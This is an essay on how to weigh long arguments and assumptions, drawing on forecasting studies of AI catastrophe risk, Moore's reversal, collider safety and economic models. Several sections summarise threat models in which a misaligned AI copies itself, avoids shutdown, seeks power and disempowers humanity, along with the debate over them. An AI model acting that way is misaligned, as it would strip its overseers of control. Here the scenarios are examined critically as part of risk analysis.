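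The table gives some of the study's questions and each group's median answers. The last two columns show the estimated risk of catastrophe by 2100 if the event happens and if it doesn't.

| Event by 2030, except where stated | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Risk if yes / no: concerned | Risk if yes / no: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that an AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
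| Evidence of misalignment appears | 40% | 1% | 20% / 12% | 0.25% / 0.15% |
| Government requires tests before AI models are deployed | 80% | 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their minds about AI risk | 30% | 5% | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
| The economy grows by more than 15% in a year (by 2070) | 43% | 2% | 26% / 20% | 0.5% / 0.1% |

A question can divide people sharply without explaining why they disagree about the risk. The two groups were 70 percentage points apart on whether government would require testing, but the answer would not have changed either group's median estimate of the risk. The question about an AI copying itself explained more of the disagreement than most, yet Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 to about 21.5 points.

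The sceptics' answers to that question help explain the small effect. A positive result would raise their estimate tenfold, but only from 0.1% to 1%, still far below that of the concerned. Someone at 0.1% also couldn't consistently expect a more than 10% chance of later moving above 1%, because those cases alone would bring the average of their possible future estimates above 0.1%. Cruxes that resolve by 2030 also provide only limited evidence about the seventy years that follow. The study didn't ask how people would react to several surprising events together, so a combination might explain more than any one of them.

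For sceptics, the most informative question was whether superforecasters would change their minds. For the concerned, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether respected alignment researchers would change theirs. Giving weight to such changes may be sensible, because experts who change their minds have presumably learned something. But these questions are a poor guide to what evidence to look for, since nobody has said what would persuade the experts.

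The groups agreed about more than one would expect from their estimates. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned 88%, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics also gave a 30% chance, and the concerned 40%, of a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and thought it would be very hard to kill everybody, while the concerned reasoned from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived.

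Rosenberg and colleagues also found that people concerned about AI catastrophe gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, while sceptics wanted demonstrations. A longer or better list of premises is unlikely to settle that disagreement, because the two sides differ on how much weight such arguments deserve.

### Fewer premises, same disputes

If six premises bias the answer, a shorter argument might do better. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from only two: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then describe four ways for humanity to survive, each with its own difficulty:

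- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough, despite the money and talent devoted to improving it.
- Humanity bans the research, although every country and company would gain by carrying on.
- Powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying us, although it may compete with us for resources and resent our attempts to control it.
- People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems, although ever more powerful systems demand ever more reliable safeguards.

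Humanity is safe if any one of these four works. Cappelen and colleagues estimate the risk by asking how likely each is to work if the earlier ones have failed. If each gets a 50% chance, the probability that all four fail is about 6%. At 70% each, it is just under 1%. They conclude that an optimist would have to be unreasonably confident to rule out a significant risk.

Catastrophe depends on four failures, so the two-premise argument now has four stages and can mislead in the same ways as Carlsmith's. If competition between countries defeats a ban, it will probably weaken oversight too, and anyone who overlooks this will underestimate the risk. The list may also make survival seem more likely simply by describing four routes to it, as the experiments on unpacking would predict. Cappelen and colleagues intended the opposite. They wanted to shift the burden of proof, so that sceptics have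 to explain how humanity survives instead of merely criticising stories of doom. That is a fair request of a sceptic who claims that the risk is negligible, but someone who is merely unsure doesn't have to explain either survival or destruction.

In 2025 Soares and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title summarises the book's argument and is conditional, so it makes no claim about when anyone will build a superintelligence, an AI better than every human at almost every mental task. The book argues that engineers "grow" modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers they can't interpret, so they can't choose its goals precisely. Training could produce an AI with strange goals of its own, just as evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction but left them craving ice cream. It says such an AI would have little reason to keep people around, and humanity would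 lose any conflict with it. The book proposes stopping the research worldwide.

Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, finds that Soares and Yudkowsky's book leaves three questions open. The first is how hard it is to align a superintelligence. Unlike evolution, AI development has engineers who can pause it and run tests, and they might use weaker AI to help align stronger AI. Soares and Yudkowsky reply that any AI able to solve the problem would already be too dangerous to trust. The second is whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, given that people could guard laboratories better and use other AI systems to watch for plots. The third is what the world will do before anyone builds a superintelligence. Soares and Yudkowsky expect safety methods that work on weaker systems to fail on the first one able to kill everybody, but Kraus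 sees no clear reason to expect such a sharp break.

These are close to Carlsmith's third, fourth and fifth premises. Much the same disputes come up in the six premises, the four survival stories and the popular book, even though each divides the argument differently. This is some evidence that the disputes are real and not just a result of how one list divides the argument, though the later authors had all read much of the same literature.

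### Which premises have since come true

The first two premises look much more plausible than they did in 2021. AI systems have since solved open research problems in mathematics, the kind of scientific work Carlsmith had in mind when he defined advanced capability, and companies now sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks. Two reviewers gave the timelines premise probabilities of 10% and 30%, which were almost certainly too low, and the incentives to build such systems are no longer in serious doubt. One could still argue about how well these systems understand power, or whether they meet every part of Carlsmith's definition.

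In an earlier tournament in 2022, the median superforecaster expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. But the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate over all 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, which also covered other risks. The errors about AI are a reason to trust the superforecasters less on timelines, but they provide little evidence about disempowerment, where most of the disagreement lies.

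Researchers still disagree about how hard AI alignment is. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, found strong evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified goals. For example, an American health-care algorithm trained to predict costs rated Black patients as less sick than they were because less money had been spent on their care. But Hadshar found no public examples of misaligned AI seeking power, and several researchers interviewed said their worry rested more on theory than on experiments. The lack of examples in 2023 is weak evidence about today's agents, which are far more capable than the systems of that time.

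Thorstad (2026) makes a more specific sceptical case in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Thorstad accepts that power would help an AI achieve many different goals, but not that an AI would therefore pursue it, let alone to the point of disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals too, but Thorstad also values fairness and other people's welfare, so wouldn't rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it. The argument for catastrophe therefore needs AI whose goals are badly wrong, not just slightly wrong. Thorstad finds that neither the usual informal arguments nor a leading mathematical theorem establishes this.

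Thorstad also asked the chatbot GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused. This counts against the old picture of an AI that takes a badly worded instruction literally because it can't interpret it any other way. It is much weaker evidence about how an AI would act during a long task with real opportunities to gain power, since an AI that can give the right answer won't necessarily act on it.

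No misaligned AI has yet done anything like a trillion dollars of damage, so the premises about high-impact failures and disempowerment are still untested. The world has also been somewhat less careless than the book imagines. Kraus points out that in the book's story about a fictional AI called Sable, the developers do no real safety testing and there is no meaningful AI regulation. Europe has already passed its AI Act, though it is unclear whether such measures would stop a dangerous system.

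Carlsmith and the superforecasters mostly agreed on the first two premises. If we treat those premises as certain and leave the other figures unchanged, Carlsmith's product rises from about 5% to about 10%, while the product of the superforecasters' medians rises from 0.2% to 0.3%. The gap between the two results widens from a factor of about 25 to a factor of about 34.

The first premise came true decades before the 2070 deadline, and this calculation probably leaves out how that affects the later premises. Soares thought a later arrival would be much safer because people would have more time to learn how to align such systems. Someone who agrees should also raise the probabilities of the later premises, while someone who thinks that practice with real systems is the best way to make them safe might lower those probabilities. Carlsmith's list can't resolve this disagreement, but it does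 help identify the most useful evidence, which would be about how far a system that had already done enormous damage could get before people stopped it.

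## May you reject a conclusion without finding the false premise?

Some people accept that the argument for AI catastrophe, or for funding the antiviral, is valid and can't say which premise is false, but still don't believe the conclusion. The British philosopher G. E. Moore gave a respectable reason for thinking they don't have to identify the false premise. Advocates find this kind of rejection infuriating. If critics ought to judge each step apart from the conclusion, it seems that those who reject the conclusion should have to name a bad step or a false premise.

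### Moore's reversal

In *Moore Against the New Skeptics*, Lycan reconstructs Moore's reply to philosophers who claimed that time is unreal. If time is unreal, then Moore did not have breakfast before lunch. But he clearly remembered that he did, so at least one premise of their argument had to be false, even if he could not say which. He answered doubts about the existence of physical objects in the same way, by holding up his two hands.

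A valid argument shows only that nobody can consistently accept all its premises and deny its conclusion. It doesn't settle whether to accept the conclusion or reject a premise. For any valid argument, Lycan therefore compares the premises with the denial of the conclusion and asks which is least plausible. Moore, for example, had to choose between his memory of having breakfast and an abstract claim about what kind of property "being past" is, and he was much surer of the memory.

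Moore's reversal doesn't violate the norm of local validity, because it relies on the argument being valid. If the conclusion is false and every step is valid, a premise must be false. Someone who says the reasoning itself contains a mistake is making a different claim and should point to the mistake.

Suppose a minister hears a valid argument with three independent premises and gives each a probability of 0.9, so the probability that all three are true is 0.729. Suppose separate evidence had already convinced her that the conclusion was only 1% likely. She can't keep both opinions, because the conclusion of a valid argument is at least as probable as all its premises being true together. One way to reconcile them is to calculate the probability of each combination of true and false premises and conclusion by multiplication, remove the impossible combination (true premises with a false conclusion),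 and rescale the rest so that they add up to 1.

| Premises | Conclusion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| All true | True | 0.007 | 0.026 |
| All true | False | 0.722 | Impossible |
| At least one false | True | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| At least one false | False | 0.268 | 0.964 |

The conclusion's probability rises from 1% to only 3.6%, and the minister should now be 97% sure that at least one premise is false. Yet each premise, taken individually, is still 64% likely to be true, so it is unfair to accuse her of evasion if she can't say which one is false.

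The result depends heavily on how improbable the conclusion was beforehand:

| Conclusion before the argument | Conclusion after it | All three premises true | Each premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 3% | 64% |
| 10% | 29% | 21% | 71% |
| 30% | 61% | 45% | 80% |
| 50% | 79% | 57% | 84% |

A minister who started at 30% should now think the conclusion more likely than not. Moore's reversal works against conclusions that people have strong reasons to disbelieve, but it gives little help to someone who merely finds a conclusion odd.

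### When the reversal begs the question

These figures assume that the minister's doubt about the conclusion comes from different evidence than her opinion of the premises. If she thinks the antiviral is very unlikely to save anyone because no single drug could work on a whole family of viruses, she is denying the efficacy premise. She should say so, since the advisers may have laboratory results to show her. But if her doubt comes from the poor record of earlier government drug programmes, she has evidence that the advisers didn't address. That evidence can count against the conclusion even if she can't tell which premise it undermines.

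Barry Stroud, one of Moore's critics, used a story about a country-house murder to illustrate the charge that Moore begs the question. An apprentice detective gets a list of everyone in the house from the secretary, eliminates all but the butler, and announces that the butler did it. The master detective objects that the list may be incomplete. The apprentice can't reply that the master detective must be wrong because the butler did it, since that belief depends on the list. Lycan answers that anyone can recognise the apprentice's mistake, which was to trust a suspect's list, and that nobody has found a similar mistake behind Moore's belief that he has hands.

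Lycan is probably right about hands, but in policy arguments people are often in the apprentice's position. A minister may feel sure that nobody will release an engineered virus, because nobody ever has, even though the advisers are arguing that new technology is about to make it possible.

Moore's reversal is also weaker against scientific premises than against philosophical ones. Lycan allows that careful observation can overturn common sense, as astronomy overturned the belief that the Earth stands still. He thinks common sense wins only against abstract principles unsupported by evidence. Some philosophers think even that goes too far. *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense* rejects the idea that common-sense claims are always more plausible, and Pickavance (2011), in *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)*, disputes a related case against scepticism by Thomas Kelly. The premises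 about the antiviral concern viruses, drugs and people, so evidence can support them. A hunch about future technology is also much less reliable than a memory of breakfast.

### Distrusting your own ability to judge

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2013) describes a friend in business who couldn't find employees with the basic skill of believing arguments. The friend thought that anyone given a valid argument should accept its conclusion, however unwelcome. Alexander defends the people who don't. He had read a crank's books rewriting ancient history and found them convincing, then found the rebuttals convincing, and then the replies to the rebuttals. After that, his finding an argument about ancient history convincing was very little evidence that it was right.

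Failing to find a false premise in an argument is good evidence for its conclusion only if you usually find false premises when they exist. Suppose a reader would be convinced by 80% of the arguments for true conclusions in some field and by 70% of those for false ones. If she thought a conclusion was 1% likely, being convinced by an argument for it should raise that only to 1.1%. An expert who would also be convinced by 80% of the arguments for true conclusions, but by only 10% of those for false ones, should go from 1% to 7.5%.

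The main objection is that this attitude protects false beliefs as well as true ones. Someone brought up in a cult could use it to ignore every argument for leaving. It also leaves people dependent on experts, who may have no settled view about a technology that doesn't exist yet. Alexander recommends it mainly for fields full of deceptive arguments and about which the listener knows little. A minister listening to virologists may be in that position, but she can hire her own virologists.

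### One long chain or many limited considerations

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes a less drastic way of resisting an argument in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). A sequence thinker breaks a decision into questions, makes a best guess at each, and accepts whatever follows from that single model. A cluster thinker looks at the decision from several perspectives and weighs what each one implies, giving more weight to those that would probably survive further investigation. A very uncertain perspective gets little weight, however large the benefits it implies. For example, an uncertain argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty gets no more weight than if its conclusion were 10 times.

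Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research towards colonising space. A sequence thinker estimates the good each does per dollar and then adjusts for possible errors. Successive cuts of 50% and 50% leave a quarter of the vaccine estimate, while successive cuts of 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% leave 1/8,000 of the space estimate. These cuts reduce space research's relative advantage by a factor of only 2,000, so if it first looked a million times better, it still looks 500 times better. A cluster thinker counts the huge estimate as one point in favour of space research, but chooses the vaccines because of their firmer calculation, better organisation, expert support and track record.

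One of Karnofsky's reasons for deciding this way is that a single bad estimate can make the result of a chain badly wrong. The economist Robin Hanson's case for cryonics used ten propositions, each with a probability between 50% and 80%. If one of those probabilities should have been 1 in 100,000, the answer was at least 50,000 times too high. Karnofsky also imagines a drunk person who thinks of a clever argument for jumping from a height. That person should ignore the argument without looking for the flaw, because they would be looking with the same impaired judgement.

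In the comments on the essay, Robert Wiblin objected that limiting the weight of each consideration makes people insensitive to scale. If astronomers discovered that the universe was vastly larger than anyone had thought, a cluster thinker who had already given space research full marks for importance would not rank it any higher. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking fails less often, but in the cases that matter most. Nick Beckstead added that one uncertain reason to fear a nuclear meltdown should outweigh several firm reasons concerning rudeness and company policy. Karnofsky didn't accept that cluster thinking does worse on average, because in cases like the drunk's, chains of reasoning lead to plainly irrational choices. Neither side had data, and Beckstead's example seems hard to answer for anyone who applies the limit strictly.

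Helen Toner raised a different worry, that cluster thinking looks very like rationalisation, where someone whose reason is refuted produces another. Karnofsky admitted to often mistaking each for the other. Beckstead proposed re-examining all the remaining reasons whenever one fails.

Sequence thinking has a simpler defect that can be fixed without any limit. Carl Shulman pointed out that enormous gaps between options often arise because people count a large benefit, such as the effect on future generations, for one option and forget it for the other. The advisers would make this mistake if they credited the antiviral with preventing the collapse of civilisation but cleaner indoor air only with preventing colds.

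A minister who thinks in clusters might tell the advisers that she sees nothing wrong with their reasoning but won't give it much weight. The advisers would then be wasting their time going through the five premises again. Karnofsky suggests firming up the estimates, even those both sides already accept, and looking for unrelated reasons that lead to the same conclusion.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

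Instead of limiting an argument's weight by feel, one can estimate the chance that it is mistaken and use the formula that Ord and colleagues apply to scientific reports. With X for the catastrophe and A for the claim that the report's argument is sound, it is:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A)

Their main case is particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened near New York, some people feared that it could create "strange matter", a hypothetical material that might convert the Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis put the probability below two in a billion per year of operation, but its argument had about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error, which is more than a million times the estimated risk.

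Cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years, and physicists had taken the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are harmless. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in this argument. Nobody would be alive to observe a destroyed planet, so people would find that their own planet had survived however dangerous the collisions were. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original. An argument can therefore be flawed even when its conclusion is right.

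The same problem arose with the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva, which critics feared might make a black hole. Michelangelo Mangano, a co-author of its main black-hole safety analysis, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). A number that small adds almost nothing to P(X), so only the second half of the formula matters. Ord and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment. With 6.5 billion people on Earth, the probability of destroying the planet would then have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument. Their standard may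 be too strict, since a flaw in a safety argument seldom gives anyone a positive reason to expect disaster.

Mangano and Steven Giddings had given three arguments, each of which would help if the earlier ones failed. Several theories imply that such black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would have to lose their electric charge to be dangerous when those made by cosmic rays are not, and they probably couldn't. If they could, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or similar black holes would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Adding a separate argument usually reduces the chance of being wrong more than rechecking the first one does.

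Critics of the formula say that it would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own paper, whose method raises a reported risk of one in a billion to about one in a million. Even if there is a 90% chance that the method is wrong, the estimate should still be about one in 10 million.

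Rechecking Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth would not have helped much. Kelvin calculated how long the planet would have taken to cool to its present temperature and got between 20 and 40 million years. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. Kelvin left out the nuclear reactions that heat it from inside, which nobody yet knew about. Ord and colleagues class this omission as a failure of theory, since his model was reasonable given the physics of the day. That may be too simple, because in 1895 Kelvin's former assistant John Perry pointed out that the Earth would be far older if heat moved more easily through its interior than Kelvin had assumed.

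Geologists who thought that rock layers needed much longer to form than the physics allowed had good grounds for Moore's reversal. Their evidence came from rocks and did not depend on assumptions about cooling, so they were right to suspect a false premise even if they couldn't fault the physics.

For the antiviral, let X be an engineered pandemic in which the drug sharply cuts the death toll. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the advisers' reasoning is right, in which case the probability of X is 0.063, and that it is 0.01 if they have made a serious mistake:

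(0.063 × 0.8) + (0.01 × 0.2) ≈ 0.052

The estimate falls only from 6.3% to 5.2%. To halve the original estimate, the minister would have to think there was about a 60% chance that the reasoning was wrong. "There's probably a mistake somewhere" is therefore a weak objection to a claim of 6%. A mistake could also mean that the estimate is too low. If the advisers have overlooked ways for the plan to succeed, so that the probability of X is 15% when their reasoning is wrong, the estimate rises to about 8%.

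### Judging the logic by the conclusion

People who reject an argument because of its conclusion may be weighing evidence, or they may just dislike the conclusion. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, found that belief often interferes with logic. They asked 120 students whether the conclusions of short arguments had to follow if the premises were true. One argument was that no addictive thing is cheap and some cigarettes are cheap, so some cigarettes are not addictive. This is valid, but the conclusion is hard to believe. Another version had the same premises but a true conclusion, that some addictive things are not cigarettes. This doesn't follow, since the premises would still hold if the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes.

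| Students who said the conclusion followed | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 8% | 13% | 6% |

Students accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions more often than valid ones with unbelievable conclusions. They did pay attention to logic, but mostly when they disbelieved the conclusion. Evans and colleagues suggest that people may simply accept a conclusion they agree with and check the reasoning only when they disagree. Alternatively, some students may have thought a conclusion followed as long as the premises didn't contradict it. The third experiment had stricter instructions about what "follows" means, but the bias remained.

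Moore's reversal doesn't excuse these errors. A student who knows that all cigarettes are addictive can infer that one of the premises is false, but that knowledge is no reason to say that the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

Liberals and conservatives make the same errors with political arguments, but in opposite directions. Gampa, Wojcik and colleagues (2019), in *(Ideo)Logical Reasoning*, had 924 visitors to a research website judge the logic of 16 political arguments, for example that dangerous drugs should be illegal and marijuana is a dangerous drug, so marijuana should be illegal. Participants got 73% right on average. Liberals and conservatives were each better at spotting invalid arguments for the other side's conclusions. The bias also appeared in a nationally representative sample and in a second study, which gave 1,489 people a short lesson in logic first. In the four studies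 of *Political ideology and environmentalism impair logical reasoning* (2023), bonuses for correct answers did not remove the effect of people's politics. PsyPost's *New research demonstrates that political ideology can taint logical reasoning* (2022) reports a Swedish study that also found the bias on both the left and the right.

Someone who says "that can't be right, so a premise must be false" should consider whether they are rejecting the conclusion because they dislike it. They can guard against this by writing down how likely the conclusion seems, and why, before hearing the argument. They can also imagine an equally good argument for a conclusion they would welcome, and ask whether they would look as hard for a reason to reject it.

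### What rejection without a diagnosis costs

You can reasonably reject a conclusion without finding the false premise if you already had strong evidence against the conclusion and the argument doesn't address that evidence. The case for rejecting it is stronger if you are poor at spotting mistakes in the field, or if the argument is long and nobody independent has checked it. But you should still become less confident that the conclusion is false, as the minister did in raising its probability from 1% to 3.6%.

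A minister who rejects the conclusion without finding the false premise doesn't know what would change her mind, and her advisers don't know what to investigate. She may also keep relying on that premise elsewhere. If her advisers wrongly assumed that a drug that stops a virus in a dish will stop it in patients, her department may be funding other drugs on the same assumption.

She will also sometimes reject a correct argument. Karnofsky, who defends cluster thinking for final decisions, admits to initially resisting several ideas that later seemed extremely important, including the case for taking some global catastrophic risks seriously. These ideas had looked like naive chains of logic, and Karnofsky had underestimated how much work others had put into checking the steps. Partly for this reason, Karnofsky thinks the world as a whole needs more sequence thinking.

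The philosopher Gilbert Harman suggested collecting the sceptical arguments that people reject and working out which premise of each to deny, and why. Lycan endorses the suggestion, which would recover some of what is lost when people reject a conclusion without finding the false premise. A government could collect and examine the proposals it turns down in the same way. If several depend on the same doubtful claim about how drugs behave in patients, it would be worth paying somebody to test that claim.

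## How do assumptions made for argument's sake come to be treated as facts?

A government department may come to rely on a doubtful claim about how drugs behave in patients without ever deciding to believe it. Perhaps someone assumed the claim to see what would follow, a colleague found the result useful, and later readers quoted the result without mentioning the assumption. Assuming things for the sake of argument is necessary for estimating conditional probabilities, and it is harmless as long as people remember that they are doing it.

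### How the "if" drops out

In the early 2000s nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, attracted some extravagant predictions. Ethicists began to discuss what people should do about immortality, mind-reading machines and universal abundance. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, objected that much of this debate followed a pattern he calls "if-and-then". A sentence begins with a technology that might be possible and moves on to a consequence that demands attention now, and by the end the possibility sounds like a certainty. (If-then commitments, which are promises to act if a specified event occurs, are a different thing.)

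His clearest example concerns ageing. If we could ever stop people ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. That is true, but people easily shorten it to the claim that anyone who doubts the research is complicit in murder. The original statement implies nothing about whether the research can succeed, so a duty to support it today depends on the further premise that it could succeed within some relevant time. The shortened version lets the speaker avoid defending that premise.

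Nordmann first argues that this reasoning persuades by sleight of hand, for example by extending a trend. In 2002 paralysed patients could spell words on a computer, by concentrating, at 2 bits a minute. Four years later they could manage 40 bits, or five letters, a minute. The draft minutes of a workshop suggested that, at a similar rate of progress, they might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020. The meaning of "a similar rate" is unclear. If patients gained the same number of bits every year, they would reach about 22 letters a minute by 2020. If their speed kept multiplying by twenty every four years, they would reach about 180,000. People speak at very roughly 700 letters a minute, so neither reading supports the date.

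Another trick is to make the imagined technology look like a continuation of existing technology. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan argued that farming, plumbing and clothes were all attempts to transcend human nature. Nordmann answered that plumbing adapts the world to people with ordinary bodies, as does all the technology we know.

Some authors also shift the burden of proof. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that any picture of 2050 without human-level artificial intelligence makes a big assumption that could well be false, so people should consider the possibility that intelligent machines will arrive within 50 years. Nordmann replied that being unable to rule something out is not a reason to take it seriously. He was right about that, since nobody can quite rule out antigravity either. But he chose a bad example, given how far AI has advanced since then, and Bostrom had only asked people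 to consider the possibility.

Nordmann contrasts this with global warming. People say that if current trends continue, the sea will cover the Netherlands. But they responded by asking whether the trend was real and whether anyone could stop it, not by calling for an ethics of life under water. Both questions are about the present, and evidence can answer them.

Nordmann next argues that ethical attention is scarce and that people waste it on incredible futures. While ethicists debated machines that would read thoughts from the brain, doctors were already using electrodes to stimulate it. Deep-brain stimulation relieves tremors and severe depression, and can change a patient's mood at the flick of a switch. Nordmann thought it deserved the attention that mind-reading was getting.

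Finally, he argues that some of the questions make no sense. We cannot imagine being something other than what we are, so we cannot judge whether humanity would be better off if more people were like Gandhi. Debaters therefore ask instead whether they could increase one trait at a time, such as memory or lifespan, as if a person were a machine with adjustable settings. This is his least convincing argument, because most people know they would rather not lose their memory. It also doesn't apply to proposals like the antiviral, which would not change human nature.

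### Should anyone study unlikely futures?

One reply to the argument about scarce attention is that severe outcomes can deserve preparation even when they are unlikely, which is why people insure their houses. If ethicists considered only present or probable problems, scientists would get no guidance about new technology until it was already in use. On this view, how much good people can do by thinking about a question matters much more than whether it is speculative. That good depends on the stakes as well as the odds, which is the idea behind expected value.

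The reply is a good argument against allocating attention by likelihood alone. Nordmann also offers no evidence that time spent on remote futures would otherwise go to deep-brain stimulation. But the reply does not justify treating a speculative premise as a fact. A homeowner who insures against a one-in-a-thousand chance of fire still believes the chance is one in a thousand, and would be foolish to move out as if the fire were certain.

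Exploratory work, which examines an imagined future without forecasting it, is also defensible. Before asking whether molecular factories would be good for society, researchers can ask whether the idea is coherent, what it assumes and how well supported those assumptions are. Nordmann accepts more of this than his tone suggests. He has no objection to philosophers' thought experiments, because philosophers learn from them without believing them. He also recommends "vision assessment", judging how credible a promised technology is and whether it would solve a problem people actually have.

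He goes too far in suggesting that we can recognise reasonable scenarios without examining them, and that we could instead check, for instance, whether research that already has funding is based on them. That might work for the promises scientists make in grant applications, but it would work badly for threats, because people planning to release a virus don't apply for grants.

### Economic models that lose their assumptions

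The economist Joseph Schumpeter criticized David Ricardo, an economist of the early nineteenth century, for a similar fault. According to the encyclopedia entry *Ricardian Vice*, Schumpeter coined that term for the habit of adding bold assumptions to an already oversimplified picture of the economy and treating unknown quantities as given. Ricardo's basic equation set net output equal to rent plus profits plus wages. One equation cannot determine four unknowns, so in Schumpeter's view Ricardo had to hold three of them constant. Schumpeter also accused Ricardo of "piling a heavy load of practical conclusions upon a tenuous groundwork".

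For example, Ricardo concluded that workers would not bear the burden of a tax on wages. This follows if real wages are fixed, because employers must then raise pay to cover the tax. But the argument assumes that real wages are fixed, and a finance minister considering the tax would want to know whether they are.

Schumpeter was probably unfair to Ricardo, who openly chose simple figures to illustrate a principle and did not believe that wages never change. Ricardo wanted Britain to pay off its debts from the Napoleonic Wars with a one-off tax on capital, and Schumpeter himself recommended much the same for Austria after the First World War. Simplifying becomes a vice only when someone gives advice as though the simplification were a finding.

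Pfleiderer (2020), in *Chameleons*, calls a model a chameleon if its assumptions have only a dubious connection to the real world but people apply its conclusions to the real economy without enough scrutiny. In Pfleiderer's account, which Foss (2014) quotes in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers*, a chameleon begins as a "bookshelf model", whose terms resemble things in the real world and whose assumptions are not quite absurd enough to dismiss.

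Suppose an economist models a government stockpile of the antiviral. To keep the mathematics simple, she assumes that every patient gets the drug within a day of falling ill, and she calculates that the stockpile would prevent 80% of deaths. That figure is useful as an upper limit. A year later, an official writes in a briefing that "research shows" a stockpile would prevent 80% of deaths, without mentioning the assumption. If a critic objects that hospitals could never work so fast, the model's defenders answer that all models are simplifications. They treat the model as a harmless exercise only when someone questions it, after it has already been used as evidence for the policy.

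Defenders of a speculative model might cite the economist Milton Friedman, who argued that we should judge a theory by its predictions, not its assumptions. Pfleiderer rejects this as a general excuse. The argument has some force for a model that has often predicted correctly, but models of engineered pandemics have no such record, so their assumptions are almost all that anyone can check. An unrealistic model in a seminar harms nobody, but assumptions matter more as the stakes rise, as the mathbabe blog post *Chameleon models* (2014) points out.

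### What the data show without help

Manski (2011) explains in *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* why analysts are tempted to assume too much. Conclusions depend on both data and assumptions, so an analyst who can't get better data can reach a stronger conclusion only by making stronger assumptions. But stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible, which Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility.

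Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for exact predictions that rest on assumptions too weak to support them. Politicians often demand such predictions. When an economist gave President Lyndon Johnson a forecast as a range of values, Johnson reportedly replied, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number," though Manski admits the story may be apocryphal.

In March 2010 the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of proposed US laws, predicted that President Obama's health-care reforms would cut federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. The office's 25-page letter gave no margin of error, and the *New York Times* reported the figure without questioning it. For the following decade, the office gave only "a broad range". The estimate for the first ten years must have been uncertain too, but Congress's procedures required a single figure for that period.

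Research on the death penalty shows what happens when analysts take the assumptions away. In 1975 Isaac Ehrlich estimated that each execution in the United States had saved about eight lives. When two later researchers made a seemingly trivial change to another team's model, its result went from eighteen lives saved per execution to eighteen lost. *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (Manski and Pepper, 2011) explains how such contradictions arise, using data from only two years. The first is 1975, when a Supreme Court ruling prevented every state from using the death penalty, and the second is 1977, by which time states with 70% of the population had legalised it again.

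| Homicides per 100,000 people | 1975 | 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| States that legalised the death penalty | 10.3 | 9.7 |
| Other states | 8.0 | 6.9 |
| Whole country | 9.6 | 8.8 |

These figures give three answers:

- Homicide in the legalising states fell by 0.6, so the death penalty seems to deter murder. This assumes that nothing else changed the rate there.
- In 1977 the legalising states had 2.8 more homicides per 100,000 than the others, so it seems to cause murder. This assumes that the two groups of states were otherwise alike.
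- Homicide fell by 0.6 in the legalising states and by 1.1 elsewhere, so the death penalty seems to add 0.5. This assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend and, for a national figure, that the law has the same effect everywhere.

All three calculations are correct. Their results differ because no one can determine from the data what the homicide rate would have been in the same states and year under the opposite law.

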